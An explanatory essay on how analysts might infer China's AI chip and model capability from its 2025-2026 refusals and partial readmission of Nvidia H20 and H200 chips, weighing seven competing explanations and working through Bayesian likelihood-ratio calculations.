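# Inferring a rival's AI capability from choices that several hypotheses can explain

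## What can be hidden about a country's AI capability

Governments and forecasters try to judge how capable rival countries are in artificial intelligence (AI), because decisions about export controls, defence spending and safety agreements depend partly on the answer. No country publishes a full account of its AI capabilities, so outsiders infer much of it from which foreign products a government allows in, what it forbids its companies to buy, and what those companies say they have built. This is difficult because countries that are strong in AI and countries that are weak in it can have reasons to act alike.

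China's treatment of chips from Nvidia, the US company that dominates the market for AI processors, is a good example. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story based on unnamed sources, reports that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips sat in Hong Kong in early November 2026 while the Chinese government withheld permission to bring them to the mainland. The United States had approved sales to ten Chinese firms, and Chinese firms needed the chips. One source said a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times the price a year earlier. Beijing had let several large internet companies have about 10,000 chips each but had approved nothing on a larger scale. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China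 but did not explain why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

A country short of AI chips was thus turning away chips it was allowed to buy. Every fact in the previous paragraph fits two explanations. The government may be confident that Chinese chips are now good enough for the country to do without Nvidia's. It could just as easily be that Chinese chips are so weak that they would lose most of their customers if Nvidia's came in freely, so the government has to keep Nvidia's out.

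### Four meanings of "capability"

The two readings also leave open what China is strong or weak in. Capability can mean installed compute, the computing power that a country's developers have available to train and run AI models. It can also mean the ability to make chips, which determines how much compute the country could install without foreign suppliers. In many discussions it means the quality of the country's best model, and in others it means how much factories, hospitals, ministries and armed forces use AI.

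A country's strength in AI models can differ widely from its strength in the hardware behind them. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study from the research firm Rhodium Group, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) converted market shares into scores from 0 to 4 for each layer of the technology. China scored 0.6 for semiconductors and 0.9 for cloud infrastructure, but 2.7 for AI models, slightly above the 2.5 of the United States. China's score for models owes much to the popularity of cheap open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download), and the same study estimates that Chinese models are three to fourteen months behind American ones in performance. Even so, the gap between the two countries' models narrowed while US firms spent far more than Chinese firms on data-centre infrastructure, about five times as much in 2022 and 2023 and ten times as much in 2025.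 Goujon and colleagues attribute the narrowing to better algorithms, evasion of export controls, loopholes in those controls, and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). An analyst would therefore have underestimated China's models by judging them from its data centres, or greatly overestimated its compute by judging it from its models.

A country's use of AI can also diverge from the other parts of its AI capability because its government may care about use more. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that matches people across most intellectual work. He said they want AI used in manufacturing, health care, research and public services, although some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do talk about the more ambitious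 goal. If Chan is right, a shortage of the most powerful chips would trouble Beijing less than it would trouble Washington.

### Chips, memory and export controls

An AI chip is a processor that performs very many simple multiplications and additions at once, which is most of the arithmetic in a neural network. Developers need this arithmetic for two jobs. In training, thousands of chips work together for weeks or months, passing enormous quantities of data through the model and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour. Running a model comes afterwards: the parameters stay as they are, and the chips use them to answer requests. (The industry calls this "inference", which invites confusion with inference in the sense of reasoning from evidence.)

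Training a model and running it strain a chip differently. A chip running a model has to fetch parameters from memory for each new piece of an answer, and its processor often sits idle until the data arrives. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips right beside the processor, shortens the wait. HBM matters for training too, and a modern AI chip without it is not competitive for large models. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, hold roughly 85 per cent of the HBM market, and the American firm Micron holds the rest. US rules ban HBM sales to China, so Goujon and colleagues expect memory to limit China's output of finished AI chips even if its factories produce enough processors. China's own candidate supplier, ChangXin Memory Technologies, planned to begin mass production of one generation of HBM in 2026, but Goujon and colleagues regarded the plan as unproven.

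Memory is one of several targets of US export controls. Since 2022 the controls have restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The most important machines are the extreme-ultraviolet lithography tools made by the Dutch company ASML, which print the finest circuit patterns. Chinese factories cannot buy them, so they must make similar patterns with older machines in several passes. Chan explains that this raises the cost of each chip and lowers the yield, the share of chips that work.

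Nvidia designed the H20 chip for the Chinese market. It has restricted processing power but fast memory, which makes it more useful for running models than for training them. The H200 is much stronger and serves both purposes. Washington blocked the H20 in April 2025, allowed it again in July, and agreed to sales of the H200 as well in December. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remain off limits. The main Chinese alternative is Huawei's Ascend series. In *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to a US Senate committee, Feith (2026) argues for tighter controls and states that Huawei's latest Ascend still trails Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. Chan is more doubtful about what controls can achieve, but he also expects individual Chinese chips to remain well behind Nvidia's. Their agreement carries some weight because the two witnesses wanted different policies.

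Analysts add up such different chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same computing power. The unit leaves out memory, so it undervalues the H20 for running models. It also leaves out the software and networking that determine how much of a chip's power developers can use. An H200 has better memory than an H100 but about the same processing power, so the stock in Hong Kong that China was declining came to some 600,000 H100-equivalents. That is close to the median estimate Feith cites for all the chips smuggled into China through 2025, which is about 660,000, or a third of China's total compute.

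### What outsiders can see

Of the four kinds of capability, the quality of a *released* model is the easiest to check, because outsiders can test it without relying on the developer's account. In July 2026 the AI security institutes of the United Kingdom and the United States published a test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot had been promoting the model at a Shanghai conference less than a week earlier. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for top US models.

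Estimates of the gap between top American and Chinese models depend on how it is measured. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the gap "has closed almost completely". Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because when models improve quickly, a small difference in score can amount to several months of work. Models that nearly tie on general tests can also differ widely in one skill, such as hacking.

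Analysts can roughly estimate a country's ability to make chips by counting factories, following equipment sales and taking finished chips apart. Yield, the fraction of chips that are usable, is much harder to learn, and so is the share of a factory's output that goes to AI chips instead of phone processors. Goujon and colleagues show how much production estimates depend on these two numbers. With the lowest yields they consider and a quarter of its advanced capacity going to AI, China could make processors for about 1.2 million Ascend chips in 2027. If half the chips are usable and half the capacity goes to AI, the figure is about five times as high, at over 6 million, before accounting for any limit from memory.

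Installed compute is partly public, because Nvidia has to report its sales. It disclosed $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, AsiaOne reported. But smuggled chips go unreported, and the estimates behind Feith's median range from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Chinese firms also rent computing power in foreign data centres, for example in Malaysia, which a count of chips in China would miss.

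Use is the least visible of the four. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares surveys of companies and finds that they contradict each other. In one from July 2024, 83 per cent of Chinese organisations said they were using generative AI, against 65 per cent of American ones, but a slightly larger share of the American organisations had fully implemented it. A McKinsey survey from March 2025 found use about equally widespread in Greater China and North America. These surveys cover civilian firms that agreed to take part. Armed forces seldom answer such questions, and outsiders know much more about what the Chinese military wants from AI than about what it has working.

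Analysts in Beijing face the same limits when they assess the United States. China's leading developers release many of their models for download, while the strongest American models are mostly closed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how many parameters their models have or how much data they were trained on, according to Fudan University's summary of the Stanford index. Some models reach only selected users. Anthropic's Mythos can find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own, and the US government responded to models of this kind by working out terms that would reserve access for trusted partners. The public got a version with more safeguards, Fable 5, which Anthropic suspended within days of its launch. American laboratories have also begun using their models to speed up work on the next ones, as Goujon and colleagues point out, so a model can add to a country's capability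 before any outsider has tested it. Epoch AI's seven-month gap is therefore between models that outsiders could test. The gap between the best models inside the laboratories may be larger or smaller.

American decisions are just as hard to interpret. Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China after a summit between the two presidents and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, and the approval came with a 25 per cent tariff on the chips. A Chinese analyst might conclude that Washington felt too far ahead to worry, but diplomacy, lobbying or revenue could also explain the decision.

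### Three kinds of evidence

Where direct measurement fails, analysts rely on public acts and statements. Declined imports are the most substantial of these, because a country that forgoes compute makes a real sacrifice. But the refusal is rarely clear-cut. The Chinese ministries did not answer Reuters' questions about the H200s, some chips got through, and in July officials had reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers for training while preferring Chinese processors for running models. A selective refusal like this may reveal more than a flat one, but outsiders have to piece it together from anonymous accounts.

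A country gives up less by announcing a ban, at least until someone enforces it. In October 2025 China's commerce ministry announced that magnets made anywhere in the world would need a Chinese licence if they contained as little as 0.1 per cent of certain Chinese rare earths. The following month China postponed the rule for a year as part of a trade truce. Goujon and colleagues doubt that Beijing could have enforced it widely and suggest that the threat of selective enforcement might be enough to get results. With chips, as with minerals, the text of a ban and what happens at the border are separate observations.

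Capability claims are statements by officials or companies about what they have or will soon have, such as production targets, chip specifications and test scores. They can also be claims of weakness. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that China's gap with the United States lay mainly in compute. Feith treats similar statements by Chinese executives as proof that export controls are working, and they may well be true. But an executive talking to investors has an obvious reason to stress a shortage that money might relieve.

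### Why one choice cannot settle the matter

All three kinds of evidence are hard to interpret for the same reason. A state's actions depend on what it has, what it wants and what it believes, so an observer who sees only the actions cannot infer any one of these without assuming the other two.

As a simplification, suppose that Chinese chips are either adequate or inadequate, that the government puts either its chipmakers or its AI developers first, and that it either trusts the United States to keep supplying chips or does not. Of the eight possible combinations, the government buys freely only in the one where its chips are inadequate, its developers come first and it trusts the supplier. In the other seven, it has at least one reason to refuse. Chinese chips are adequate in four of those seven and inadequate in three. A large purchase would therefore have revealed all three unknowns,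 but the refusal rules out only one combination and is weak evidence about whether the chips are adequate.

The Chinese government may not have a single aim. Feith suggests that some in Beijing want to force Chinese laboratories onto Huawei's chips, while others may be holding out for Blackwells or already getting better hardware through smuggling and rental. Officials also act on their own estimate of Chinese chips, which may be wrong. If Huawei has promised them more than it can deliver, they may refuse Nvidia's chips out of sincere but mistaken confidence. An outsider who correctly reads the refusal as a sign of confidence would then overestimate Chinese chips too.

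For judging whether Chinese chips can replace Nvidia's, the price of H200 servers is better evidence than Beijing's refusal of imports. Whatever Beijing's motives, companies would be unlikely to pay three times last year's price for H200s if Huawei's Ascend chips served them as well. However, the price comes from one unnamed person, and buyers may be paying partly to avoid moving software written for Nvidia's chips onto Huawei's.

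## China's refusals of Nvidia chips, 2025 to 2026

Before China turned away the H200s in Hong Kong, it had turned away Nvidia's weaker H20, starting in the summer of 2025. Over the next sixteen months, its government discouraged, blocked and partly readmitted Nvidia's products. It published very few of these decisions, so outsiders learned of most of them from unnamed people in companies or government.

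### From the H20 to the H200

Washington allowed Nvidia to sell the H20 again in July 2025, after China had pressed for looser export controls in tariff talks. Within weeks the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, announced that it had summoned Nvidia to discuss alleged security risks in the chip. Officials also urged Chinese companies not to use the H20 for AI work, though Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, noted in the Taipei Times that August that China had issued no outright ban. Nvidia stopped making the chip anyway, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia Thrown Out of China* (2025).

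An order to stop buying followed on 17 September. Tech Policy Press' *The Rise and Fall of Nvidia's Geopolitical Strategy* describes it as a ban on buying the H20, but others at the time understood it to cover Nvidia's chips in general. The regulator published no text that would settle the question. The scope matters because a government needs less confidence in its own industry to refuse the deliberately limited H20 than to refuse everything Nvidia sells. In November 2025 news organisations reported, again citing unnamed sources, that Beijing had barred foreign AI chips from data centres that receive state money.

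The American decisions are on the public record. In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, and in January 2026 the US Commerce Department changed its licensing policy to match. Sellers had to show that the exports would not reduce supply for American customers and that the chips had passed independent testing in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Also in January, Chinese customs officers reportedly began stopping H200s at the border, another step known publicly only from unnamed sources. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, told investors in May that the company had so far earned nothing from the H200 in China, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026).

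In July, two unnamed people told the news site The Information that Chinese officials would relax restrictions and let Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek buy some H200s if the companies stated how many they needed and why. The total might stay below 200,000. Another anonymous source gave the South China Morning Post a similar account. China's embassy in Washington said only that the country's position on US chip exports had been consistent.

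ByteDance and Tencent received the first sizeable deliveries in August, about 10,000 chips each. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* attributes this to a Financial Times story based on two unnamed sources. Each purchase needed separate approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. Regulators also wanted the companies to keep most of their remaining allowance in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run so many chips. By early November, according to the Reuters account, about 600,000 H200s were waiting there.

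The last step was Nvidia's decision to halt shipments, which Kress announced on 17 November. Washington had issued new rules on Chinese access to advanced chips one day earlier. Jensen Huang, who had arranged the H200 deal with Trump, had resigned as chief executive the previous week (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026), but he has since returned. While the halt lasts, a lack of new H200 deliveries to China is no longer evidence of what Beijing wants.

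### Seven explanations

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, gave the sufficiency explanation for the September 2025 order, which is that China refuses foreign chips because its own are good and plentiful enough. A week after the order, Ng (2025), in *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race*, called China's willingness to cut off Nvidia "a strong sign of its faith in its domestic capabilities". As evidence, he cited DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a model trained on 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which joins 384 Ascends to compete with an Nvidia system of 72 more powerful chips.

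Neither example shows that China could do without Nvidia. Leading models train on far more than 1,000 chips, and a design that needs about five Huawei chips to replace each Nvidia chip is useful only if Huawei can make enough of them. The Financial Times had already reported in August that DeepSeek delayed a new model because it could not train it on Huawei's hardware, even with Huawei engineers on site. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's to run the model. Companies that thought Huawei's chips were equally good would also hardly have needed an order to stop buying Nvidia's. This last point does not rule out Ng's reading, because firms with years of software written for Nvidia's chips might prefer them even after Huawei's had become adequate.

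If the order is meant to protect Chinese chipmakers, it is a sign of weakness, because Beijing is guaranteeing them sales while their products are still worse or scarcer. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, leaned towards this explanation in August 2025 when he said that the Chinese were worried about Nvidia's chips "becoming the standard in China". Thorbecke found that simplistic, since Nvidia was already the standard. Yang and Tong argue more fully that Beijing forces domestic chipmakers to grow, whatever the gap in performance, by taking away Chinese companies' freedom to choose. Guaranteed customers would help Huawei with software as well as revenue, because its chips become more useful as more developers write programs for them.

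Huang preferred a bargaining explanation, that China refuses chips to gain leverage in trade or export-control talks. After the September order he said that China and the United States had "larger agendas to work out". Thorbecke also thought that the security complaints kept up pressure in the trade talks. The timing gives this explanation some support, since China turned down the H20 in September and Washington offered the much stronger H200 in December. An article in The National Interest (2025) took that offer as proof that China had become a peer able to exert pressure quietly. It also said that China "doesn't even want" the chips, while conceding that they were better than domestic ones. But China then blocked the H200 as well. Bargaining explains this second refusal only if Beijing was holding out for something even better, such as Nvidia's Blackwell chips. That version of the explanation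 is very hard to refute, because any refusal can be interpreted as a step towards a better offer.

Chinese officials gave security as a reason for refusing the chips. According to Miller's *trump wants china addicted to nvidia*, Beijing told its regulators to look for "loopholes and back doors" in Nvidia's chips. Nvidia publicly denied that its chips had back doors, which are hidden features that give an outsider access or control. One much-quoted attack on Nvidia appeared on a social-media account of the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese state media, judged the attack to be far from an official rebuke and thought it was meant to make Nvidia squirm. The security explanation also includes the fear that Washington will cut off supply later. Washington's three-month block on the H20 and the later halt to H200 shipments support this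 part of the explanation. Within a week of the halt, *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted Chinese experts who expected US pressure to speed up the move to domestic chips.

The substitution explanation holds that China can refuse official imports because its firms get foreign compute by smuggling or by renting it abroad. EconoTimes' *China Seeks to Push Out Nvidia but Still Needs U.S. AI Chips* (2026) summarises a commentary by Jeff Smith, director of the Asian Studies Center at the Heritage Foundation, that combines this with the protection explanation. Smith was responding to a claim by Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence company Anduril, that Beijing welcomed Huang's resignation because it did not want Nvidia's chips sold to Chinese companies. Smith thought Luckey was half right, because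 Beijing wants Nvidia out in the long run but needs its chips now. On his account, Beijing therefore allows a few legal imports, tolerates smuggling and rental, and largely reserves the domestic market for Huawei and for running models. This would explain why Beijing has alternately blocked and allowed imports since mid-2025, which looks erratic if one assumes that it has a single aim.

The low-priority explanation is that Chinese leaders value frontier AI less than their rivals assume. No prominent figure argues that this explains the chip refusals, but Chan's testimony about Beijing's priorities gives it some support. A government that cares most about putting AI to use might accept slower frontier progress in return for a stronger chip industry.

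Under the bluff explanation, China refuses chips to appear stronger than it is. Thorbecke suggested something close to this in August 2025, when she wrote that Beijing might be "putting on a show" of not wanting American chips until domestic ones were ready. She expected Beijing's warnings to be too weak to stop companies from buying. At that point the refusal had done China little harm. The September order and the block on the H200 went much further, because for months they kept out chips that Chinese companies wanted. Beijing may still have hoped to look strong, but after January 2026 its refusal was real.

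### Huawei, the AI companies and the state

Several of these explanations can be true at once because "China" includes parties that want different things. Huawei, in Smith's account, wants American chips kept out so that Chinese software companies have to buy Huawei's. Tencent, ByteDance, Moonshot and DeepSeek urgently need Nvidia chips. The government wants both the best chips and domestic ones, and Jimmy Goodrich of the research organisation RAND pointed out in August 2025 that those goals conflict.

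The permit system of July 2026 looks like a compromise between the two camps. AI companies can get some H200s for training, where Huawei's chips are weakest, while officials steer them towards Chinese processors for running models. According to *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026), applicants must also explain why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs. This rule would make little sense if officials thought Chinese chips were adequate for all work.

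The internet regulator raised the security concerns, while the planning commission decides on each import. Objecting to foreign chips is a normal part of a security regulator's job, so its objection is weak evidence about the quality of Huawei's chips. If Huawei's lobbying led to a refusal, that would suggest Huawei expected to lose customers in open competition. Ng's inference from the September order depends on a third possibility, that the people who issued it had compared the chips and were satisfied.

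The AI companies' actions are better evidence about the chips themselves, since these companies have to train models on them. But because they bear the cost of changing suppliers, they will tend to overstate how much they need Nvidia. When the US government moved in November 2026 to restrict Chinese firms' use of data centres abroad, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, warned that training of next-generation models might be delayed. Lau was in a position to know, but a company that wants more import permits also has a reason to say this publicly.

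### What came out afterwards

Much of the evidence that emerged in 2026 counts against the sufficiency explanation, starting with the July reopening. Analysts told Feng that Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the frontier training bottleneck" while domestic chipmakers caught up. This is weaker evidence than an official admission would be, but the decision to let in chips for training supports their account. That decision also weakens the low-priority explanation, since a government indifferent to frontier models would have had little reason to make an exception for the companies that build them. The reopening is still consistent with the protection explanation, because the exception was small and left Chinese chipmakers most of the market for running models.

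The tripled price of H200 servers also weakens the sufficiency explanation, because few buyers would pay it if Huawei's chips served as well. In late October 2026, a buyer was paying roughly $115,000 for each chip and its share of the server, while the reported official price was about $27,000 for the chip alone. Part of the difference arose because the block itself made the chips scarce. The price is also evidence against a strong version of the substitution explanation, since Chinese firms would not have bid it up so far if smuggling and rental had given them all the foreign compute they wanted.

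ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which US rules allow, at a combined list price above $35 billion, according to an AsiaOne report based on an earlier Reuters story. In December 2025, Nvidia asked Washington for permission to sell 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). That application shows what Nvidia hoped to sell and may exceed what Tencent had agreed to buy, so the graphics-card orders are firmer evidence of demand. The orders don't show that Beijing will let the cards in. If it did, that would weaken the back-door version of the security explanation, because Beijing would be admitting millions of Nvidia processors while keeping out thousands of others on security grounds.

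In November 2026 the New York Times reported that the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, had been helping Chinese companies acquire and smuggle advanced chips for at least two years. A working group under the minister, Chen Yixin, led the effort, according to The Hitavada's *China's spy agency made advanced AI chips priority* (2026). The Times relied on unnamed current and former security officials from Asia, the United States and Europe, some of whom may favour tighter controls. But some of the background is public. In April 2026 Chen wrote in a Communist Party journal that China must step up its struggle against the technology blockade and promote AI innovation, according to 陳 (2026), *紐時：中國國安部秘密推動AI晶片「反封鎖」行動至少2年*, on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk.

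If the Times is right, its report most weakens the low-priority explanation, since a government does not assign its intelligence service to obtain something it cares little about. It also weakens the claim that Beijing refused the chips for fear of back doors, because the agency responsible for state security was helping to bring them in. It does not weaken the explanation that Beijing feared a later cut-off, which would be a good reason to stockpile. The report fits the substitution explanation, but the operation was at least two years old by November 2026, so it began before China's first refusals in the summer of 2025. The report therefore shows that Beijing wanted more chips than Washington allowed, but leaves open whether smuggled chips were the reason it later felt able to turn down legal ones.

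Smith's explanation, which combines protection and substitution, fits these facts better than the others, though fear of a cut-off is a plausible further motive. It was also among the last to appear, so by November 2026 Smith could draw on more than a year of Chinese behaviour, whereas Ng wrote one week after the order he was explaining.

### How many chips China refused

How much weight the refusal deserves depends partly on its size, but the public figures are inconsistent. The most reliable is Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to late October. At $27,000 a chip, a price reported early in the year, that is about 89,000 H200s. At $20,000 it would be 120,000, and at $35,000 it would be 69,000. Kress's category, "licensed Hopper data centre products", may also include more than bare chips.

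All of these figures exceed the known deliveries. Reuters reported that "several" internet companies received about 10,000 chips each, which would total 50,000 if there were five. The rest may have gone to Chinese customers in Hong Kong, as regulators had requested, or to buyers the press has not identified. The estimate is below the ceiling of 200,000 that The Information reported in July. Nvidia apparently did not expect the sales either, since it had assumed no data-centre revenue from China in its outlook for that quarter.

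At the same price, the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth about $16 billion, nearly seven times the reported sales, so Nvidia's figure cannot include most of them. The most likely reason is that Nvidia still owned them. In August the Financial Times had reported that Nvidia was holding around 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers. If Nvidia did still own them, many of the chips in Hong Kong were stock it had built in the hope of selling, and 600,000 overstates the number that Chinese companies had bought but could not bring home.

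Companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the US Commerce Department approved licenses for about 879,000, according to records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) made public. At least 225,000 of the approved chips, and probably 300,000, were from Nvidia's American competitor AMD, depending on how one reads the entry for the video company Kuaishou in EconoTimes' breakdown. That leaves at most 580,000 to 655,000 for Nvidia.

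The stock in Hong Kong would therefore have used up nearly all the Nvidia licences issued by May, or slightly exceeded what they allowed. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips should have needed licences. Yet the records, dated 11 May, mark the approved sales as "Approved, not shipped", and in July a Commerce Department official told Congress that "very few" chips had gone. Either several hundred thousand H200s moved to Hong Kong between July and early November, perhaps partly under licences granted after May, or the figure of 600,000, which comes from two unnamed people, is wrong. The published records do not show who owned the chips, which licences covered them or how many had a Chinese buyer.

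## How far one ambiguous choice should move an estimate

Andrew Ng took the September 2025 order as a strong sign that China trusted its own chips. To check that reading, an analyst has to judge how probable the order was if Chinese chips were adequate, and how probable it was if they were not. Bayes' rule then gives how far those two probabilities should move the analyst's estimate.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

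Let A be the hypothesis that Chinese chips are adequate, B the hypothesis that they are not, and E the refusal of foreign chips. P(A | E) means the probability of A given that E has happened. There are two ways to calculate the probability that A is true and E also happens, and they must agree:

P(E) × P(A | E) = P(A) × P(E | A)

The same holds for B. Dividing the equation for A by the equation for B removes P(E), the overall probability of a refusal, which would be hard to estimate:

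P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)]

The left side is the revised odds of A against B. The first bracket is the prior odds, or the odds before the refusal, and the second is the likelihood ratio.

Jack Zlotnick, a CIA analyst, explained the rule in *A Theorem for Prediction* with two boxes of poker chips. In one box 60 per cent of the chips are red, and in the other 40 per cent. A gambler who does not know which box is in front of him starts with even odds. If he draws a red chip, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.4, so the odds that he has the mostly red box rise to 3 to 2. A blue chip would lower the odds by the same factor. If he puts each chip back after drawing it, the odds after 12 red and 8 blue draws are just over 5 to 1.

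When the likelihood ratio is 1, the odds do not change, however surprising the event is. If a refusal had been a one-in-a-hundred event whether or not Chinese chips were adequate, analysts would have learned nothing about the chips from it. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* gives an example from CIA work on the Middle East in the 1970s in which the ratio is close to 1. An analyst thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Israel is planning to attack Syria within 30 days. Israel's finance minister then describes the economy as one of war and scarcity. The analyst considers such a remark 99 per cent probable if Israel is planning an attack and 80 per cent probable if it is not, so the estimate rises only to 12 per cent.

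People easily overlook the second of those percentages. Pope and Jøsang (2005), in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses using Subjective Logic*, repeat an example in which analysts detect krypton gas in a Middle Eastern country and infer that the country is enriching uranium. But krypton can also be used to find pipeline leaks, so an oil producer may well have it without any nuclear programme. For China, the equivalent question is how often a government with inadequate chips would turn foreign ones away.

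### Adding up the motives

A government with inadequate chips could have several motives for refusing imports. The probability that it refuses is therefore a sum:

P(choice | capability) = sum over motives of P(choice | capability, motive) × P(motive | capability)

Each term is the probability that the government has a certain motive, multiplied by the probability that it refuses given that motive. An analyst who thinks of only one motive, wanting as much compute as possible, might give a government with inadequate chips a 0.1 probability of refusing. If a government with adequate chips has a 0.8 probability of refusing, the likelihood ratio is 8, and a refusal raises the probability of adequate chips from 20 to 67 per cent. The table adds other motives for the government with inadequate chips. All its numbers are illustrative.

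| Main motive | Probability of motive | Probability of refusal given motive | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee sales to domestic chipmakers | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.320 |
| Gain leverage in talks | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.120 |
| Avoid dependence on a supplier that may cut it off | 0.15 | 0.7 | 0.105 |
| Get as much compute as possible | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.570 |

The likelihood ratio is now 0.8 divided by 0.57, or 1.4. The same refusal lifts the estimate only from 20 to 26 per cent, because the analyst has recognised that a government with poor chips would often refuse too. A long list of motives is not enough to lower the ratio this much, since far-fetched ones add almost nothing to the probability that such a government would refuse. The ratio approaches 1 only when the motives are probable and would usually lead to a refusal.

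The figure of 0.8 for a government with adequate chips may be too high, since such a government has less need for a ban. Lowering it to 0.4 gives a ratio of 0.7, which makes the refusal weak evidence that the chips are *inadequate*. Judgements about motive can therefore change the direction of the update as well as its size.

A similar problem arose in CIA experiments with Bayes' rule. Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* describes a large country that threatens a small neighbour and then moves troops towards the border. An analyst at the time might have divided "no invasion" into two cases, depending on whether the large country applies extreme pressure short of war. Earlier threats have already made the case without such pressure very improbable, and troop movements are almost as likely under extreme pressure as before an invasion. The likelihood ratio is therefore close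 to 1, although with hindsight the movements look like strong evidence of a coming invasion. *Extending Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses Method to Support Complex Decision Analysis* (Valtorta, Huhns and colleagues, 2005) handles such cases by placing intermediate variables between a hypothesis and the evidence. A motive can be one of these variables.

### A worked example

The next example applies the sufficiency, protection and bargaining explanations to two events. China refuses Nvidia chips, then later admits a few to ease a shortage of chips for training. The probabilities are again illustrative, and I assume for now that no other explanation is possible. Before the refusal, each explanation is a hypothesis about what the Chinese government has or wants.

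| Explanation | Prior | Probability of refusal | After refusal | Probability of limited reopening | After reopening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 20% | 0.8 | 24% | 0.1 | 6% |
| Protection | 50% | 0.7 | 53% | 0.5 | 62% |
| Bargaining | 30% | 0.5 | 23% | 0.6 | 32% |

Multiplying each prior by the probability of refusal under that hypothesis gives 0.16, 0.35 and 0.15, which add up to 0.66. The probability of sufficiency is now 0.16 divided by 0.66, or 24 per cent. The refusal was more likely under sufficiency than under either alternative, but sufficiency gained only four percentage points because the refusal was fairly likely under the alternatives too.

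The reopening moves the estimate much further than the refusal did. A government with enough good chips would have little reason to admit foreign ones for training, so the probability of reopening under sufficiency is only 0.1. The probabilities here assume the government has already refused the chips, because the two acts are not independent. Repeating the calculation lowers the probability of sufficiency to about 6 per cent. Against the other two explanations combined, the refusal favoured sufficiency by a ratio of 1.28, while the reopening counted against it by more than 5 to 1.

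Chinese chips could be adequate even if the sufficiency explanation is wrong, because a government that is bargaining might also have adequate chips. If it does in 30 per cent of cases, and this does not affect how it behaves, the probability of adequate chips starts at 29 per cent, rises to 31 after the refusal and falls to 15 after the reopening. Forecasts of China's capability should use this probability, which the refusal changes even less than it changes the probability of the sufficiency explanation.

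Other analysts could defend different inputs. From a prior of 20 per cent, a likelihood ratio of 0.5 for the refusal would reduce the probability of sufficiency to 11 per cent, and a ratio of 2 would raise it to 33 per cent. Sufficiency would remain less likely than not across that range. To raise its probability to 80 per cent, the refusal would have to be sixteen times as probable under sufficiency as under the alternatives. Since no probability can exceed 1, governments in the other situations could then refuse at most about 6 per cent of the time. Such a low rate is hard to believe for a government with chipmakers to protect and trade talks under way.

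The analyst's prior affects the estimate more than the refusal does. At the original likelihood ratio of 1.28, an analyst who starts at 10 per cent ends at 12, and one who starts at 50 ends at 56, so they still disagree about as much as they did before the refusal. The conclusion from the reopening depends less on the exact probabilities assumed. If the probability of reopening under sufficiency were 0.3 instead of 0.1, the estimate for sufficiency would still fall from 24 to 15 per cent.

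Several weak pieces of evidence can together move an estimate a long way. In 1967 the CIA reanalyzed the evidence on whether the Soviet Union would send strategic missiles to Cuba, starting from odds of 10 to 1 against in January 1962. Friction between Havana and Moscow counted slightly against the missiles, at 1 to 1.2, and reported Cuban hints of new military strength counted for them, at 1.5 to 1. The odds moved to 3 to 1 against by mid-September and to even in early October. Zlotnick warned that the reports covered so few separate subjects that the starting odds could dominate the result. The analysts also knew by 1967 that the missiles had been there, which may have influenced their ratios.

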